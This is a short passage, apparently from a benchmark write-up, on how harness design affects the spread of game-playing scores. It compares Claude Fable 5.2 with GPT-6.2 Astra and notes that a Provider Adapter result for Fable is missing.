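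The Standard harness is still useful for telling models apart, because its scores span more than 30 points, while scores of 97.5 and 100 percent leave almost no room for comparison. Removing help in ARC-AGI-3 separates models that would otherwise all succeed, whereas the harness in *lmgame-Bench* separated models that were all failing. But the Standard harness ranks models by how well they manage with only their visible notes. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that measure, and without a Provider Adapter result for Fable, nobody can say which of them plays these games better when both can keep their reasoning.
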